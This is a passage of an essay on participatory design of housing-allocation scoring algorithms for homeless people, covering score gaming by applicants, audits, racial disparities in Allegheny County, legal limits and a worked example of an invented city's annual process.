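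People who attend may still feel pressure to give only supportive feedback, as Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* warns. The pressure would be much stronger for someone whose next home depends on the agency asking the questions. Stapleton and colleagues held two of their seven workshops for parents only, and Kuo's team met people individually and passed anonymous comments between groups. A housing agency could copy both methods and hire someone independent to run the sessions.

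### Voting for oneself, and gaming the score

Everyone on the list is competing for the same homes. A parent may sincerely think that children should count for more, and a man who has slept outside for ten years may think the same about time on the street, but each would also have a better chance of getting a home if their view were adopted.

Including people who are not on the waiting list reduces this problem, especially recently housed people, who know the system and no longer need a home from it. The agency could also score panel members' applications with the previous year's weights, so that members could not directly vote themselves up the list. They could still help people like themselves, and perhaps they should, since a process that excluded all self-interest would exclude most of what affected people know about their own needs.

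People start gaming a score once they know what it rewards. Los Angeles policymakers told Johnston and colleagues that some applicants and case managers gave "fluffed up" answers because both knew that a higher score led to housing. One formerly homeless person told Kuo's team that they got in by being a good test taker.

Agencies often respond to gaming with secrecy. In Los Angeles, officials withheld some information about the process from clients, partly for this reason. A city can't withhold that information and also let people choose the weights. Secrecy is also unfair, because a client with an experienced case manager will probably learn the rules while someone like Jones does not.

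Using records instead of people's own answers makes lying harder but puts people who have few records at a disadvantage. Kuo's participants mentioned people who avoid hospitals after bad treatment there, young adults, the newly homeless, and patients of free clinics that keep no records.

Checking answers afterwards is probably better. Das cites research showing that audits of what people report about themselves can encourage honesty, though scarcity changes the problem. Suppose an exaggerated answer raises a household's chance of a home from 5 to 30 percent, and the only penalty is losing the home if the agency finds out. The agency would have to check more than five out of six successful households before honesty gave a household the better chance. With only 100 homes, it could check every successful household before handing over the keys. The checks would have to allow for poor records,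 since a woman who fled a violent partner may have given false details to stay hidden.

### What no set of weights can repair

Allegheny County's experience is the clearest reason not to put too much faith in the score. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) studied 6,542 assessments of single adults there, from before and after the county replaced the VI-SPDAT questionnaire in 2020. The questionnaire had given white people higher scores on average. The new score treated the two groups about equally, and staff followed it.

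| Share who got into a housing programme | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new score | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| After the new score | 19.5% | 23.3% |

More people of both races got help, but the gap between them didn't close. Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to eligibility. White applicants were more likely to have a disability or to count as chronically homeless, both of which help people qualify for certain programmes.

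They also blame the backup questionnaire, which county staff use when they have few records on someone. The higher of the two scores counts. White applicants took the questionnaire about twice as often, because the county had poorer data on them. Among people who took it, 30 percent of white applicants and 15.4 percent of Black applicants got into a programme. Only 399 assessments used the questionnaire, and the racial difference is no longer statistically clear after accounting for eligibility and other factors.

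Among people with both scores, the two were unrelated, so the rule of taking the higher one is a bit like rolling a die twice and keeping the better result. If each score were equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10, one score would average 5.5 and the higher of two would average 7.15. The rule has a good reason behind it, since people with thin records would otherwise score too low. But it looks like a technical detail, and a panel that voted only on weights would never see it.

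The remedy is to let the panel question every layer of the system, including eligibility and backup rules, and to make the agency report how many people each layer excludes. Some homes should also be allocated without the score. If the agency reserves ten homes for people whom outreach workers nominate, the man in the abandoned houses has another way to get one. This would bring back some favouritism, so the workers should have to write down their reasons.

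### Unpopular groups and legal limits

The best-known warning about citizens choosing who gets help comes from Seattle, where a committee in the 1960s decided which patients would get scarce kidney dialysis. Das quotes a later judgement that the committee "relied heavily on criteria of social worth", weighted toward economic status. A panel choosing weights wouldn't see names, but it could make similar judgements by deducting points for addiction or a criminal record.

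Affected people won't always agree about protecting one another. Some of Kuo's participants thought a fair score had to consider race because of the discrimination Black people face. Others, including a homeless participant who identified as African American, thought race shouldn't matter.

The city could help protect a group by banning certain penalties before the panel meets or by guaranteeing the group a minimum number of homes. A ban is simpler and doesn't require people to prove they belong to the group. A minimum gives stronger protection but can cause resentment, especially if one group always comes first. In an example from *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026), strict priority makes refugees' chance of housing look 26 percent higher to someone who isn't a refugee. Weighted priority, which spreads homes across groups, reduces the difference to 13 percent.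 The city should therefore keep minimums small and explain them.

The law also rules out some choices. Under HUD's homelessness programme, permanent supportive housing is for people with disabilities and families with a disabled member, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HUD's FY2026 Continuum of Care Program Competition*. Los Angeles policymakers said that undocumented people can't receive it, and some buildings accept only veterans or people with HIV. Because federal rules favour the most vulnerable, a panel that gave most weight to expected benefit might also endanger the city's funding. Officials may be unsure where the limits are. In its *Housing and Homelessness Committee Report* (2025), the Los Angeles City Council asks city agencies whether the local priority system matches the federal requirements on severity of need.

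The limits can also change halfway through a cycle, so a local panel could spend months choosing weights for allocating homes that the city then can't afford to run. In 2026 HUD tried to move funding away from "housing first", which offers people a home without first requiring treatment. It argued that the policy had spent billions while homelessness rose to record levels. In September an appeals court let the changes proceed (Nehme, 2026, *Many in CT could lose housing as court OKs HUD funding changes*). On 20 November a federal judge blocked HUD's latest version, a ruling that an advocacy group said had potentially kept nearly 100,000 formerly homeless people from returning to the streets (Raw Story, 2026, *Nearly 100,000 saved from the streets as judge blocks Trump admin move*). The National Homelessness Law Center counted this as the fourth such defeat (2026, *Court strikes down Trump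 administration's homelessness policies for the fourth time*).

### A vote that changes nothing

The sponsor can defeat the process without cancelling it by offering only options that lead to the same result, as in the earlier example where every set of need weights gave applicant A the flat. *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) draws on earlier work to argue that participation within a frame set by others can't redistribute the power to set that frame. Sometimes the sponsor has little choice. In *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021), public-sector staff told Delgado, Yang and colleagues that legislation had required some risk tools, so people could discuss how to use them but not whether to.

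The agency can show when a vote would change little by publishing how many of the 100 homes would go to different households depending on which option wins. If only three would, the vote isn't worth participants' time.

Overrides can also happen quietly. One Los Angeles policymaker told Johnston and colleagues that if a politician calls about a particular client, "we have to do it", whatever the person's score. In the county Kuo studied, staff and charities remembered sessions about the algorithm before it started, but no follow-up afterwards. Publishing the number of exceptions, with the reason for each, would make such calls harder to hide.

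For larger overrides, the usual proposal is to require the agency to adopt the panel's result or publish its reasons for refusing. This would probably help, but it is weak on its own, since the transplant network's board gave its reasons and changed the lung weights anyway. The dispute over federal homelessness funding suggests a way to strengthen it. *Related Ruling*, a federal court filing, describes a decision against HUD for changing its funding priorities without the public notice and comment period that the law requires. HUD would not have had to follow the comments, but a court could stop it for failing to ask for them. A city could similarly bar new weights from taking effect until the agency has answered the panel in public.

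### One year in an invented city

Take the same city, with 1,000 households on its list and 100 homes to fill in a year.

In January the council sets the limits. It lists the legal requirements, bans points for race, and bans penalties for addiction or a criminal record. The agency publishes last year's results, and staff visit shelters, clinics and food queues to collect proposals. Any proposal, including one for a lottery or a change to the eligibility rules, goes to the panel if 30 homeless people support it.

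In February the agency draws 40 people by lot: 20 from the list, 10 homeless people who aren't on it, and 10 who have recently been housed. Paying each person $60 per session for six sessions would cost $14,400, plus food, transport and childcare.

In March and April, an independent facilitator explains the system and holds some sessions for homeless members only. The panel then sees how last year's applicants would have fared under each option. All the numbers here are invented.

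| Option | Sleeping outside (300) | In shelters (450) | In cars or with relatives (250) | Extra households housed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.8 on need | 58 homes | 32 | 10 | 52 |
| Weight of 0.5 on need | 42 | 38 | 20 | 58 |
| Weight of 0.2 on need | 24 | 43 | 33 | 63 |
| Lottery | 30 | 45 | 25 | 50 |

Lowering the weight from 0.8 to 0.2 gives 34 fewer homes to people sleeping outside, but leaves 11 more households housed after two years. People can debate this trade-off without knowing what a weight is. In a secret ballot, the panel chooses a weight of 0.5 for 80 of the homes. It reserves 10 for people nominated by outreach workers and allocates the last 10 by lottery.

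The lottery gives each of the remaining 910 households only about a 1 percent chance of a home, but it leaves no household without a chance. The housing agency could also compare lottery winners with losers to learn what difference a home makes, though with 10 winners a year this would take a long time. Das notes that researchers matching refugees to cities built good prediction models because past placements had been random.

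In May the council either adopts the result or votes publicly to reject it and explains why. In June engineers test the new score on the old list, looking for groups whose chances change unexpectedly. From July the agency uses the new weights, gives each household its score and an explanation, checks the answers of households about to receive homes, and records every exception.

In December an outside auditor checks whether the software used the weights the panel chose, and who received the homes. The auditor can catch a wrong weight in the first year but may need several years to detect bias, because one year's results can mislead. If a group makes up 30 percent of the list and the ranking is unrelated to membership in the group, it will get 30 of 100 homes on average, but chance alone could easily make that anywhere from 21 to 39.

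| Step | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| Open agenda | Biased lists of options have undermined fair votes elsewhere, but the 30-supporter rule is conjecture |
| Paid panel drawn by lot | Winterthur shows it can work for culture grants; nobody seems to have tested it for housing scores |
| Explanations and separate sessions | Small studies with homeless people and affected parents support them |
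| Simulated results | Transplant policy has used them, but their effect on homeless people's choices is unknown |
| Secret ballot | Good evidence from Afghan villages that it weakens leaders' influence |
| Reserved and lottery homes | Mostly conjecture, based on known gaps in the records |
| Adopt or explain | Conjecture, with some support from court cases on public comment |
| Audit | Allegheny and Los Angeles show that audits can find bias; whether a city acts on them is another matter |

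The cycle as a whole is conjecture, even though there is evidence for some of its parts. Changing the weights every year might also be too frequent, since a household could rise to the top of the list in June and fall in July. A city could make such reversals less common by changing the weights every two or three years while still auditing them annually.

### Leaving it to the council or the experts

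A serious argument against holding such a process at all is that elected councillors answer to everyone, including taxpayers and people who will become homeless next year, and only they can pay for more homes. They can also correct a bad scoring system. After the investigation in Los Angeles, the councillor who chaired the housing and homelessness committee introduced a motion citing it. The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024) reports that a year later the responsible agency was changing its approach.

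Experts also have a good claim to be in charge. Data analysis showed how little the VI-SPDAT predicted, which no panel could have measured by discussion. An error in a score can leave someone outside to die, which is a strong reason to want decision-makers who understand error rates. The agency's staff would also have experience that a new panel of 40 each year would lack.

Councils and experts were already in charge when agencies across the country adopted a tool with little evidence behind it. In Los Angeles, it took journalists to get the council's attention. A thousand homeless households are a tiny share of a city's voters, so a councillor who ignores them risks little. Expertise doesn't settle questions of value either, as the disagreement among the 13 policymakers showed.

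The Los Angeles project suggests a way to divide the work. The advisory board helped choose the outcome and rewrote confusing or upsetting questions, while researchers measured accuracy and bias. Neither group could have done the other's job very well. When the researchers first produced a shorter questionnaire, community members thought it left out important things, so the researchers revised it. In a pilot with 49 clients and 18 case managers, both clients and case managers liked the result. The CESTTRR team warns that fairly identifying vulnerable people doesn't guarantee that a city will share out homes fairly, so the project is stronger evidence for shared control of the score than for improvement in the whole system.

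A council could therefore keep control of the budget and the legal limits, and let a panel advised by experts set the weights. The council should also keep the power to reject the panel's choice, because a panel drawn by lot can make a terrible decision and voters can't remove its members. This arrangement fails if the council leaves the panel too little to decide, for example by reserving 95 of the 100 homes in January, so that the panel's weights apply to only five.
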